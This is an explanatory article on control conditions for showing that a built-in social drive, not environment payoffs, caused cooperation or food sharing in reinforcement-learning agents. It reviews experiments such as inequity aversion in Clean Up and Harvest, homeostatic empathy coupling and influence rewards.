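# Control conditions for showing that a built-in social drive, not the environment's payoffs, caused an agent's social behavior

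## What it means to say that a built-in drive caused social behavior

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. At each step it receives an observation of its world (often a patch of a grid containing food, walls and other agents), picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. Learning changes the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones.

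Researchers who want to study social behavior in such agents sometimes give them a reward with two parts:

r = r_env + λ · r_soc

The environment payoff, r_env, is the reward the agent gets from events in the simulated world, such as eating, regardless of its drives. The other part of the reward, r_soc, is a built-in drive, a term the designer fixes before learning starts to represent an innate motive. It might be a penalty that grows with a partner's hunger. The weight λ sets how much the drive counts, and at λ = 0 the agent's only reward is the environment payoff.

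Suppose an agent with the hunger penalty learns to hand over food. An agent without the penalty may do the same if its partner tends to give some back, and in that case the penalty does not explain the behavior.

### Why researchers build social drives into agents

Researchers study built-in social drives partly for scientific reasons. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues wanted to learn which individual dispositions lead groups of people to cooperate, and to build agents with the same dispositions.

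The rest comes from AI safety, specifically a proposal by Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem (the cortex, the striatum and some other areas), which starts out random and learns within a lifetime, and a Steering Subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem), whose circuits the genome specifies. The Steering Subsystem contains the innate drives, which Byrnes treats as roughly the brain's reward function. He wants to know how the social drives work because someone may one day build artificial general intelligence (AI with a human-like range of abilities) using algorithms similar to the brain's, and people would then want it to care about their welfare. One approach, which he calls "social-instinct AGI" in *Two paths forward*, is to reverse-engineer the drives behind human social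 and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in the machine.

Some of the circuits Byrnes proposes can produce unkind behavior. The "compassion / spite circuit" in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* produces compassion towards people one likes and spite towards people one hates, though he regards the specific circuits as the speculative part of his theory. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he also points out that a person who shares someone else's bad feeling can get rid of it either by helping the sufferer or by shutting the sufferer out. A reward term that copies distress from partner to agent gives the agent the same two options. Its choice depends on what its environment allows and what it must give up for each option, so researchers have to run the simulation to find out whether the agent helps, because they can't tell from the formula alone.

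A small group of volunteers started the aintelope project in 2022 with a toy world, a simple learning agent and a list of more than sixty candidate instincts. They planned to show first that a few simple instincts can shape complex behavior in a single agent, and then that a few are enough for prosocial behavior in groups. The *aintelope project update* of early 2024 describes hackathons, work on a simulated savanna, experiments on fast learning, and a Foresight Institute grant for two members, but it contains no result on prosocial behavior.

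Roland Pihlakas, one of those two members, has since published a suite of grid-world tests, described in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024). An agent in these tests gets a cooperation score each time it lets the other agent access the resources. A score like this can serve as a measurement or as a reward. If the experimenter keeps it out of the training signal, any sharing has another cause. If it is part of the signal, the agents share because they are rewarded for it, and the result is mostly evidence that reinforcement learning works.

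### A drive and a payoff are the same kind of number

The learning algorithm receives only the sum r, with no information about which part came from which source. A reward of 1 from an apple and a reward of 1 from sympathy affect the policy equally. Barto, Singh and Lewis write in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that reinforcement learning algorithms "don't care" what generates reward signals. Byrnes illustrates this in *Two subsystems* with a learning algorithm that can get very good at either chess or Go, depending on the reward and data it gets.

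Barto and colleagues argue that all reward signals arise inside the agent, so an inside source can't be what makes one of the two numbers "innate". The reward from food depends on how full the animal is, and the reward from satisfying curiosity depends on events in the outside world, so both mix inner and outer information. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews psychological evidence against the idea that intrinsic rewards are learned, meaning that an animal comes to like them because they used to precede food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with anything. A learned reward also stops motivating an animal unless it keeps occurring with the primary reward it predicts, whereas the chance to explore remains motivating without such pairing.

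Singh and colleagues conclude that no hard-and-fast computational feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. They still hold that intrinsic rewards are in place from the start of the agent's life, put there by evolution in animals and by a designer or an automated search in programs. To illustrate this, Barto and colleagues built a six-by-six grid world with two boxes that can hold food. The agent's fitness goes up by one with each meal, but its reward function may attach value to other things, such as whether a box is open. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions to find the ones that led the learning agent to eat most. A function that rewards the agent for manipulating boxes can do well in this search, even though manipulating a box does not itself add to fitness. An observer could not tell from the reward value alone whether the agent received it for eating or for playing.

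Other writers draw the line in other places. For *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward is intrinsic if the program computes it only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, with no use of hidden properties of the environment. By that standard a sympathy term that takes the partner's true energy level straight from the simulator's memory is not intrinsic. It is still a built-in drive, since the designer fixed it beforehand. (An agent can also learn to infer the partner's state from what the partner displays, as some agents do in Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).)

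Calling a drive innate is a claim about where it comes from, which is hard to establish in people or animals. Byrnes argues in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that the wish to feel liked or admired is innate. His evidence is that children crave admiration from very early on, in situations where it gets them nothing, and that adults would be far more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks thinks well of them than that an obscure bureaucrat does, even when the bureaucrat could do more for them. Both observations are meant to separate the wish from its payoffs. He adds that the wish seems to be universal across cultures but to vary a lot from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does.

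In a simulation, we already know the drive exists because the designer wrote the term for it. To say that this term caused the behavior means that the behavior goes away when the same agent is trained again in the same world with λ set to zero. An agent trained this way is called a drive-ablated baseline. Identical agents can end up behaving differently because each run starts from a different random seed, so the comparison has to be between averages over many independent runs. The result also holds only for the world, partner and amount of training that the experimenter chose, and this limitation is the main source of difficulty.

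### Rival explanations and the controls for them

A rival explanation is another cause that would produce the same observed behavior. Five recur in this kind of experiment.

| Rival explanation | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The environment payoffs suffice | A matched baseline, run across a parameter sweep |
| The term only helped exploration | A withdrawal test |
| Any added reward would do | A placebo reward |
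| A general drive, such as curiosity, does the work | Agents that have the general drive and lack the social term |
| The agent responds to a cue and not to the partner | Observation masking, and trials that show the cue without the partner |

A matched baseline is a drive-ablated agent that keeps everything else the same, including the inputs, network, tuning effort and training time. The inputs need to match because a drive that depends on the partner's state usually comes with an extra input showing that state. If the experimenter removes both, a difference in behavior may be due to the lost information. A parameter sweep repeats the comparison over a range of environment settings, such as the food supply or how much the helper gives up.

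Another, subtler explanation is that the drive only aided exploration. An agent that starts by acting at random may rarely help, or may help but never connect the act with a payoff that comes much later. A bonus for helping overcomes both problems, and the environment's payoffs then sustain the behavior. The drive did cause the agent to learn to help in the time allowed, but it is not why the agent keeps helping. In a withdrawal test, the experimenter removes the drive after the agent has learned to help, continues training, and checks whether the helping lasts. Training has to continue because an agent that has stopped learning will keep helping even if the payoffs don't sustain it.

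A second check relies on a mathematical result. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) proves that a designer can attach a correcting term to any added reward so that the set of optimal policies stays the same. A social bonus corrected this way may still steer or speed up learning, but it cannot make a policy optimal that wasn't optimal without the bonus. If agents with the corrected bonus end up helping as much as agents with the raw one, the environment's payoffs probably already favored helping. However, the proof uses the true long-run values of states and actions, while a working program only has estimates, so the check depends on how accurate those estimates are.

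A placebo reward has the same size and frequency as the candidate drive but no social content. It controls for the possibility that any extra reward makes agents more active or changes how fast they learn, and that helping rises along with everything else. Curiosity needs a separate control because it is not an arbitrary reward. In the version that Barto and colleagues describe (the idea is Jürgen Schmidhuber's), the agent gets reward for improving its predictions. In a bare grid world, the partner may well be the only thing the agent can still learn about, so a curious agent could stay close to it without any social motive.

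The gosling is the classic example of a drive that responds to a cue. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a baby goose imprints on a conspicuous object that it sees and afterwards follows it around. In nature that object is almost always the mother, but goslings separated from their mothers have imprinted on boots and boxes. Byrnes suspects that a crude image detector accepts anything roughly mother-like. If he is right, an innate drive does cause the following, and an ablation would come out positive because a gosling without the drive would not follow. But the further claim that the gosling responds to its mother as a mother would be false. Experimenters can test that claim by observation masking, which hides or corrupts part of what the agent sees, or by putting a boot in the pen.

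### A worked example

A numerical example illustrates the first three rival explanations. Suppose helping reduces the agent's reward by c = 2, and with probability p the partner later reciprocates, which adds b = 5. The help is worth v = 4 to the partner. The agent's drive adds λ = 0.5 times the partner's gain to the agent's own reward, so each act of helping adds 0.5 × 4 = 2.

Without the drive, helping is the agent's best choice only if the reward it expects in return is greater than the reward it gives up, that is, if 5p > 2. The drive adds 2 to the reward for helping, so the condition becomes 5p + 2 > 2.

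| Setting | Net gain from helping, drive off | Net gain from helping, drive on | Who helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, c = 2 | +0.5 | +2.5 | Both agents |
| p = 0.2, c = 2 | −1 | +1 | Only the agent with the drive |
| p = 0.2, c = 5 | −4 | −2 | Neither agent |

The drive has the same weight and adds the same 2 points in all three rows. An experimenter who ablated it at p = 0.5 would see no change and might report that it does nothing, while one who ablated it at p = 0.2 would report that it determines the behavior. At the higher cost, ablation again shows no change, this time because the drive is too weak to change the agent's choice.

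In general, the agent helps when p·b + λ·v > c, so the drive changes the outcome only when the cost c lies between p·b and p·b + λ·v. Outside that range, the agent acts the same with or without the drive, and running more seeds will not reveal an effect. This is the reason to run parameter sweeps. The claim that "the drive causes helping" is also incomplete without the range of settings over which it is true.

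With the same payoffs, we can predict the result of a withdrawal test, in which an agent trained with the drive continues training after the drive is removed. At p = 0.5, helping should last, since each act still brings in 0.5 on average. At p = 0.2, helping should fade, since each act now loses 1 on average. Suppose the baseline agent at p = 0.5 had never learned to help, perhaps because a single act brings either +3 or −2 and the agent gave up after some early losses. The ablation alone would then have suggested that the drive was sustaining the behavior, even though the payoffs are enough to sustain it.

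The choice of placebo also affects what an experiment can show. With p = 0.2 and c = 2, suppose the drive is replaced with a flat bonus of 2 for every act of helping, whatever it does for the partner. The agent helps, because 1 + 2 exceeds 2, and its behavior looks the same as the sympathetic agent's. But when the partner has no use for the help, so that v = 0, the agent with the flat bonus goes on helping, while the sympathetic agent stops because 1 is less than 2. A bonus that arrives at random moments, unconnected with helping, is a much weaker test, because it leaves the threshold for helping unchanged and the agent does not help. If the drive produces helping and the random bonus does not, the experimenter has shown only that the reward must depend on helping. To show that it must depend on the partner's welfare, the experimenter has to vary the partner's need.

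Real agents learn these thresholds only roughly, and they choose long sequences of actions, whereas the example has a single choice. The arithmetic can be used to decide where to look for an effect, but not to predict its size.

### Clean Up and Harvest

Many of the experiments take place in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by free riding but all do better if all cooperate. Hughes and colleagues use a slightly wider definition for games with many players and many steps. An agent must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it cooperates among defectors. Defecting must also bring more reward than cooperating when few others cooperate (which they call fear), when many do (greed), or both.

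The wider definition of a social dilemma includes games where selfish agents can cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, a two-player game with fear and no greed, neither player gains by switching alone once both cooperate, so selfish learners may settle on cooperation without a social drive. Calling a game a social dilemma therefore does not rule out the explanation that payoffs alone produced the cooperation.

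Two such games have become standard benchmarks, as *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes them.

In Clean Up, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect from an orchard. As waste slowly builds up in a river, fewer apples grow, and eventually none do. Agents can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do so and get no reward for it. Each agent does best by collecting apples while others clean, but if nobody cleans, the apples stop growing. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, five agents start with a river already too dirty for any apples to grow. They can also fine one another with a beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

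In **Harvest**, also called Commons Harvest, cooperating means holding back rather than working. Agents again get a reward of 1 for each apple, but apples grow back only near other apples. Hughes and colleagues set the chance of regrowth at each step to 0.05 with three or more apples close by, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. If agents eat every apple in a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Eating quickly therefore gives each agent more reward at first but leaves the group with less later.

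The names Clean Up and Harvest each cover several versions of a game. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent games, Clean Up has seven players, and its beam removes the target from the game for 50 steps instead of imposing a fine, as it did in the earlier version. In *SocialJax* (2025), a newer implementation, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps, so agents can eat before anyone has cleaned. The Harvest regrowth chances in *SocialJax* are 0.025, 0.005 and 0.001, between half and a fifth of the older values. These differences change the payoffs, as did the changes that moved the agents from one row to another in the worked example, so a drive that caused social behavior in one version may not cause it in another.

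Hughes and colleagues tested inequity aversion as the drive in both games. They subtracted two penalties from each agent's own reward, one for the average amount by which others were ahead of it (a rough stand-in for envy) and one for the average amount by which it was ahead of others (guilt). Both penalties used smoothed recent rewards, since agents seldom eat at the same moment. Agents without the penalties failed to reach good group outcomes in either game. In Clean Up, when all five agents in a group had the guilt penalty, two of them ended up doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, one agent with the envy penalty among five was enough, because it fined the others for overeating, though the fines used up much of the group's reward.

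The ablation suggests that the drive caused the behavior here, at least for that learning algorithm and those settings. Some doubt remains because the inequity-averse agents could observe every player's smoothed reward, and a matched baseline would have to observe it too. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. They took this as a sign that inequity aversion works as an early warning, penalizing the agent when it does the damage, long before the resulting loss. The delayed penalty is a fairly good placebo, and its failure is evidence against the idea that any added reward would produce the benefit. But an early warning also helps agents learn. Free riding in these games ruins the group's harvest in the long run, so the drive may have helped agents find policies that their own payoffs already supported. A withdrawal test could check this.

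To separate the drive from payoffs more cleanly, Hughes and colleagues built a much smaller game, Dictate apples. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and all the apples are in the left one. The left agent can press a button that sends every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room. The right agent cannot reciprocate, so pressing can only lower the left agent's own payoff. Agents without the drive left the button alone, as a selfish player would, while guilty agents pressed it significantly more often. In the terms of the worked example, p is zero, and the drive has to make up for everything the agent loses by giving.

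## Food sharing between two agents with the empathy term switched on and off

In Dictate apples, the drive compares how much the two agents have eaten. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, uses a similar one-way arrangement, but its drive depends on how hungry the partner is. Its simplest world imitates experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which two capuchin monkeys sat on either side of a mesh. Only one could reach food, and it shared with the other. In the simulation, the agent with the food is called the Possessor, and the other, called the Partner, can only wait.

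### A reward for becoming less hungry

Each agent has an energy level and a set point, the level it should stay near. The drive D measures how far the energy is from the set point and is never negative. The Possessor's reward is the fall in its drive from one step to the next:

r_{t+1} = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

The constant β only scales the reward. The reward is positive when an agent becomes less hungry, negative when it becomes hungrier, and zero when its hunger doesn't change.

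In the simplest world, energy is either High or Low. The drive is −ln P\*, where P\* measures how desirable a state is and equals 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. The drive is therefore about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. With β = 1, an agent's reward is 2.94 for going from Low to High and −2.94 for falling back.

The empathy term adds half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

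D = D_possessor + 0.5 · D_partner

The Possessor now earns 1.47 when the Partner recovers and loses 1.47 when the Partner runs low. The factor 0.5 is the weight λ of the built-in drive, and setting λ to zero gives the drive-ablated baseline.

### Knowing about hunger and being moved by it

An agent with the empathy term might share more food because it cares about the Partner's hunger or because it receives information about that hunger. Yoshida and Man switched the caring and the information on and off independently, which gives four conditions.

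| | Possessor does not observe the Partner's energy | Possessor observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 | None | Cognitive |
| Weight 0.5 | Affective | Full |

The names come from psychology, where cognitive empathy means working out how someone else is doing and affective empathy means sharing the feeling.

The cognitive and full agents have the same inputs, network and training time, and differ only in the weight on the empathy term. The cognitive agent is therefore the kind of matched baseline that the inequity-aversion experiments needed.

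### Three worlds

In the food-sharing world, an agent with High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1 at each step and stays there until it eats. The Possessor can either EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's to High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

The grid world has five positions in a line, with the Partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right. The Possessor has to fetch the food and can then eat it or carry it to the Partner. Energy is now a continuous number with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 per meal. The drive is the energy squared. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

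In the third world, a two-dimensional field, both agents can move, fetch food, eat it and pass it to each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it. While both can move, each has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7. The episode ends when either agent's energy falls below −1.

Yoshida and Man trained agents 20 times in each condition using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions did not learn to help in any of the three worlds, and their episodes stayed short. Agents in the "affective" and "full" conditions learned to share, and both members of the pair survived much longer.

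Seeing the Partner's energy state made an agent's help better targeted when the drive was on, but produced no help without the drive. In the food-sharing world, affective agents could not see when the Partner was Low, so they passed food very often and kept the Partner oversupplied. Full agents passed food more selectively, when the Partner was Low. In the grid world, affective agents again fed the Partner at all sorts of energy levels, and the Partner's drive fluctuated more.

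The main measure is how long both agents stay alive, which is only indirect evidence of helping. In the first two worlds, survival time is good evidence because the Partner can eat only what the Possessor passes. In the field, both agents can feed themselves, but an accident hits one of them about every 1,000 steps, and an agent stranded at −0.7 starves 300 steps later unless the other brings food. A pair that never helps should therefore last about 1,300 steps on average, even if both agents are good at feeding themselves. Pairs that regularly last much longer must be rescuing each other.

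### Why a selfish Possessor never shares

Yoshida and Man used the rules of the food-sharing world to work out what a selfish Possessor should do. If the Possessor eats, its energy will be High at the next step. If it passes while High, it has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, and if it passes while Low, it stays Low. The Partner never gives anything back. Eating is therefore best for the Possessor in every state, whatever the probability of that drop.

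The same argument predicts that the cognitive agent will fail, because knowing the Partner's energy is useless to an agent whose best action is to eat either way.

For the agent with the empathy term, the best action depends on who is hungry. When the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, the Possessor earns 1.47 by passing and risks an expected loss of 0.29 (a 10% chance of losing 2.94). Looking one step ahead, it should pass in this case at any empathy weight above 0.1, and its weight is 0.5. When both are Low, the Possessor earns 2.94 by eating and only 1.47 by passing, so it should eat first.

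The analysis also partly substitutes for a withdrawal test. Passing food never improves the Possessor's own payoffs in this world, so nothing would sustain the sharing once the empathy term was removed.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, concluded that agents motivated by self-regulation need an additional coupling for prosocial behavior to arise, and the 2025 paper repeats the claim. The analysis supports this claim only for worlds built so that sharing never benefits the sharer (p = 0 in the earlier worked example). In a world where the Partner could return the favor, a selfish Possessor might share.

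The field does not test the necessity claim under favorable payoffs either. Accidents happen only while both agents can move, so an agent is safe from them while its partner is stranded and exposes itself to them again by rescuing the partner. A selfish agent therefore has little reason to rescue its partner, even though it may one day need rescuing itself.

### A world where the selfish agent rescues

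Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, ran a similar ablation and included a world where the payoffs do favor the helpful act. They based the task on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats on the way, and some of them have a person inside.

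The empathy term rewards actions that improve the trapped person's situation. The agent judges that situation using values learned from its own experience, which can include getting stuck in a vat. Another term penalizes damage to the surroundings. The table shows the share of people rescued near the end of training in runs without the damage penalty.

| Position of the occupied vat | Environment payoff only | With the empathy term |
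|---|---|---|
| On the shortest path to the goal | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Off to the side | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| Near the shortest path, in a C-shaped layout | 0.003 | 0.998 |
| Reachable by a detour | 0.035 | 1.000 |

When the vat blocks the shortest path, an agent without empathy rescues almost everyone. Tong and colleagues explain that it smashes the vat to get to the goal sooner. The rest of the ablation supports this explanation, since adding the damage penalty with the empathy term still off reduces rescues in that world from 0.987 to 0.003. So whether the empathy term looks necessary depends on the layout, just as it depended on p in the worked example.

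### The rule that ends the episode

In all three of Yoshida and Man's worlds, the episode ends when either agent starves. A rule like this can reward helping indirectly, because a selfish agent that keeps earning reward until the episode ends has a reason to keep its partner alive.

If the Possessor in the food-sharing world received +1 for every step that the episode continued, its total reward would depend on whether it shared. When it only eats, an episode lasts about 15 steps on average, because half of the Partners start Low and last 10 steps, and the rest start High and take an average of 10 steps to become Low before lasting 10 more. Yoshida and Man used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the value of a reward by 1% for each step of delay, so the total discounted reward for the short episode would be about 14. A Possessor that alternates between eating and passing can keep both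 agents going to the limit of 2,000 steps, for a total of nearly 100.

The selfish Possessor would therefore learn to feed the Partner even with the empathy weight at zero. In the cognitive condition, it could learn to pass food when the Partner was hungry. The experimenter might then conclude that observing need is enough to produce helping, although the Possessor was only protecting its own reward.

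The homeostatic reward does not create this incentive. Added up over an episode of T steps without discounting, it comes to

β(D_0 − D_1) + β(D_1 − D_2) + … + β(D_{T−1} − D_T) = β(D_0 − D_T)

Every drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward depends only on the first and last drives. A selfish Possessor that starts High and ends High earns zero in total, whether it lives for 15 steps or 2,000.

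With discounting, the loss from a drop in energy and the gain from recovery do not cancel exactly. A Possessor that drops to Low loses 2.94, and when it eats on the next step the recovery counts for 0.99 × 2.94 = 2.91. Each drop and recovery leaves it with a net loss of 0.03, so living longer very slightly reduces its total reward. The Possessor can gain by reducing its initial hunger, but that takes only one meal, which it can eat long before a neglected Partner ends the episode.

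The grid results are consistent with this reasoning. A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps. In later grid experiments, cognitive agents averaged between 295 and 368 steps, roughly as long as the Partner would last on its own.

So the shared ending seems harmless in these experiments, but only because of how the reward is defined. If the reward were −D at each step, even an agent with High energy would lose 0.05 per step, and a selfish Possessor could lose less in total by letting the Partner starve.

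A simpler precaution is to remove the rule. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the four conditions in a small hand-written planner and let the actor's episode continue after the partner's death to avoid hidden incentives of this kind. The planner, which does not learn, looks up to ten steps ahead and picks the actions that lead to the best predicted internal state for itself. In a corridor with food at one end and the partner at the other, planners without the coupling ate the food themselves, even when they had access to the partner's energy. Planners with the coupling carried the food across and passed it to the partner at step 9. They finished with an energy of 0.605 instead of 0.745, while the partner finished with 0.27 instead of 0.02.

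The result also rules out the explanation that coupling only helps agents explore, since nothing in the planner depends on exploration. But as Sanyal acknowledges, the cognitive version could not have helped, because the partner's energy doesn't affect the planner's score when the weight is zero. The experiment therefore confirms that the code does what its design implies, but doesn't show whether observing need would lead a more complex agent to help. Coupling was not always sufficient, since none of the weights Sanyal tried produced a rescue when the agents used up energy faster.

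### A decoder that had learned nothing

In the experiments so far, the Possessor receives the Partner's true energy from the simulator. Yoshida and Man also tested whether the Possessor could infer it from an outward expression, as an animal reads a face. A fixed random network turns each agent's energy into an expression made of five numbers, which both agents can see. Both agents have the same network, to represent that they belong to the same species. The Possessor trains a second network, the decoder, to recover its own energy from its own expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and uses the result in the coupled drive.

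They repeated the grid experiment with decoders that kept their random starting weights, to check whether learning to read expressions matters. The table gives the pair's average survival in steps, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs. In the cognitive and full conditions, the Possessor observed either the Partner's raw expression or the decoded energy.

| Decoder and observation | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
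|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 2147 ± 558 | 2625 ± 499 |
| Trained, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | – | 2812 ± 368 |
| Untrained, raw expression | 368 ± 31 | 1628 ± 795 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Untrained, decoded energy | 295 ± 26 | – | 1182 ± 791 |

Affective agents with an untrained decoder kept the pair alive for 1,628 steps on average, more than four times as long as cognitive agents did. Yoshida and Man did not expect this. They found nothing similar in the food-sharing world, where energy has only two values, and suspect that the grid world's continuous energy caused it.

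The result counts against the claim that accurate empathy caused the helping, at least for affective agents. Their survival intervals are about 1,590 to 2,700 steps with a trained decoder and about 830 to 2,420 with an untrained one, so the data do not clearly show that training helped them. The evidence is better for full agents, because training more than doubled their survival and the intervals do not overlap. The broader claim that the coupling caused the helping is well supported, since agents without the coupling never did much better than an unfed Partner.

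A random decoder may work because of the type of network used, although Yoshida and Man do not discuss this possibility. The network consists of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If a ReLU network has no constant offsets, its output grows in proportion to its input as the input moves away from zero in one direction. The decoded value would then move steadily away from 0, upwards or downwards, as the Partner's energy fell from 0 to −1. The direction makes no difference because the estimated drive is the square of that value. A random decoder would therefore give the Partner's true drive multiplied by some positive number, which has the same effect as changing the weight from 0.5.

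With constant offsets the match is looser, and some random decoders would register starvation as relief, so Possessors with those decoders would have no reason to feed the Partner. A mixture of good and bad decoders would fit the wide intervals in the untrained rows. Yoshida and Man could check this by comparing the decoded drive with the true one in each run. If the explanation is right, the decoded and true drives should rise and fall together in the pairs that lived long.

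On this account, the untrained decoder is inaccurate, but its output still depends on the Partner's hunger, so it is not a placebo reward. A stricter control would remove that dependence, for instance by feeding the decoder expressions recorded in other episodes. Sanyal ran a version of this control by giving the coupling an incorrect value for the partner's energy, and the planner stopped helping. A learning agent might respond differently, because it could adapt to the false signal during training.

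Later work also suggests that a social drive can work despite considerable error in an agent's estimates of others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) gave each agent a model of its own reward, which it applied to what it saw happen to others, much as the Possessor applies its decoder. In Clean Up, agents that valued the others' estimated rewards collected 1,512 apples as a group, against 1,530 for agents that received the true rewards. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest, the estimates became systematically wrong, yet groups that used them still produced about as much as groups with the true rewards. The true rewards did help in Harvest, where the estimates were poorest. Agents with the same benevolent preference collected 657 apples there with the true rewards and 416 with the best use of the estimates.

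A model learned from an agent's own experience can fail completely if the agent lacks the relevant experience. Mohamed and colleagues found this in Escape Room, a game where some agents must take a penalty of 1 to hold a lever so that others can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10. At the start nobody gets through the door, so no agent learns that leaving brings a reward, and the estimated benefit to others stays at zero. Agents that added these estimates to their own reward in the simplest way never cooperated, while agents that used the true rewards reached the best possible score. The Possessor's decoder may have a milder form of the same problem, since a Possessor that stays well fed gives its decoder few examples of starvation.

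Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents by rescaling each agent's own reward, with no information about the others. In Harvest, these agents collected a total of 302 as a group, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish agents, and scored higher than every group with a social drive on a measure combining total harvest and equality. Changing the size of the reward was enough to produce behavior that looks like restraint. Rescaling could not have made the selfish Possessor share in the food-sharing world, because eating remains its best action at any positive scale. But in Harvest, restraint can also benefit the agent that shows it, so an experimenter can mistake better learning for a social motive.

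## A reward for influencing others, and baselines that match everything else

The drives covered so far depend on how well another agent is doing. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead rewarded agents for changing what other agents do, whether or not the change benefited anyone. Unlike inequity aversion, this drive doesn't require agents to see one another's rewards. They also compared their agents with baselines that had the same information, or the same kind of network, but no influence reward.

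### How the influence reward works

An agent's reward at each step is r = αe + βc, where e is the environment payoff, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights.

To work out how much agent k influenced agent j, the program compares two predictions of j's next action. One takes account of what k actually did, and the other is an average over everything k might have done, weighted by how likely k was to do it. The influence reward is the gap between the two predictions, added up over the other agents:

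c = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k) ‖ p(a_j) ], where p(a_j) = Σ_ã p(a_j | ã) · p(ã)

Here a_j is j's next action, a_k is k's actual action, and ã stands for each action k might have taken. The probabilities also depend on what j sees and remembers at the time. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each of j's possible actions, we multiply its probability given what k did by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the average one, then add up the results.

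Suppose agent j is cleaning the river in Clean Up and can't see the orchard, but agent k can. Agent k is equally likely to walk towards the orchard or stand still.

| What k does | j goes to the orchard | j keeps cleaning | Influence reward for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Stands still | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.21 |

The reward for walking is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. If j ignored k, the rows would be identical and k would earn nothing. The average reward, 0.21, is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action helps predict the other.

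The reward also depends on how often k walks. If k walked only one time in ten, j's average chance of going to the orchard would be 0.36, and k would earn 0.64 for walking and 0.01 for standing still. Its average reward would fall to 0.07.

The formula includes neither apples nor j's welfare. If k aimed the fining beam at j, and j fled with the same probabilities, k would earn the same reward. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also notes that the influence reward ignores whether the influence benefits either agent.

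One influencer in Clean Up learned to walk only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stand still, so its movements showed the others whether there were apples they couldn't see. The others had a reason to respond because they were looking for apples. An agent can gain influence over partners like these by being informative, but whether this works depends on what the partners are trying to get.

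### What each baseline holds constant

All the agents learned in groups of five, using A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The versions differ as follows.

| Version | Others' actions visible | Network that predicts others' actions | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | No | No | No |
| Visible actions | Yes | No | No |
| Basic influence | Yes | No | Yes |
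| Prediction as an auxiliary task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influence from predictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent can influence only partners that can respond to its actions, so Jaques and colleagues let agents see what others were doing, even when those others were out of view. That information could improve coordination by itself, so agents in the visible-actions baseline also receive it. The cognitive condition in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing experiments controlled for information in the same way.

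In the basic version, the program unrealistically reads the partner's action probabilities straight out of the partner's network. In a later version, each agent trains its own "model of other agents" to predict their next actions, and uses the predictions to estimate its influence. This model shares its early layers with the agent's policy, so learning to predict others may teach those layers to pick out useful features of the scene, and the agent may then play better without any social motive. To control for this possibility, the agent in the auxiliary-task baseline still trains the predictor but gets no reward based on it.

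Jaques and colleagues found that visible actions and the auxiliary task each helped somewhat, and that agents with the influence reward ended with higher collective reward than either baseline in both games. Their final group scores are below, with the earlier inequity-aversion scores for comparison.

| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
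| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from predictions | 392 | 588 |

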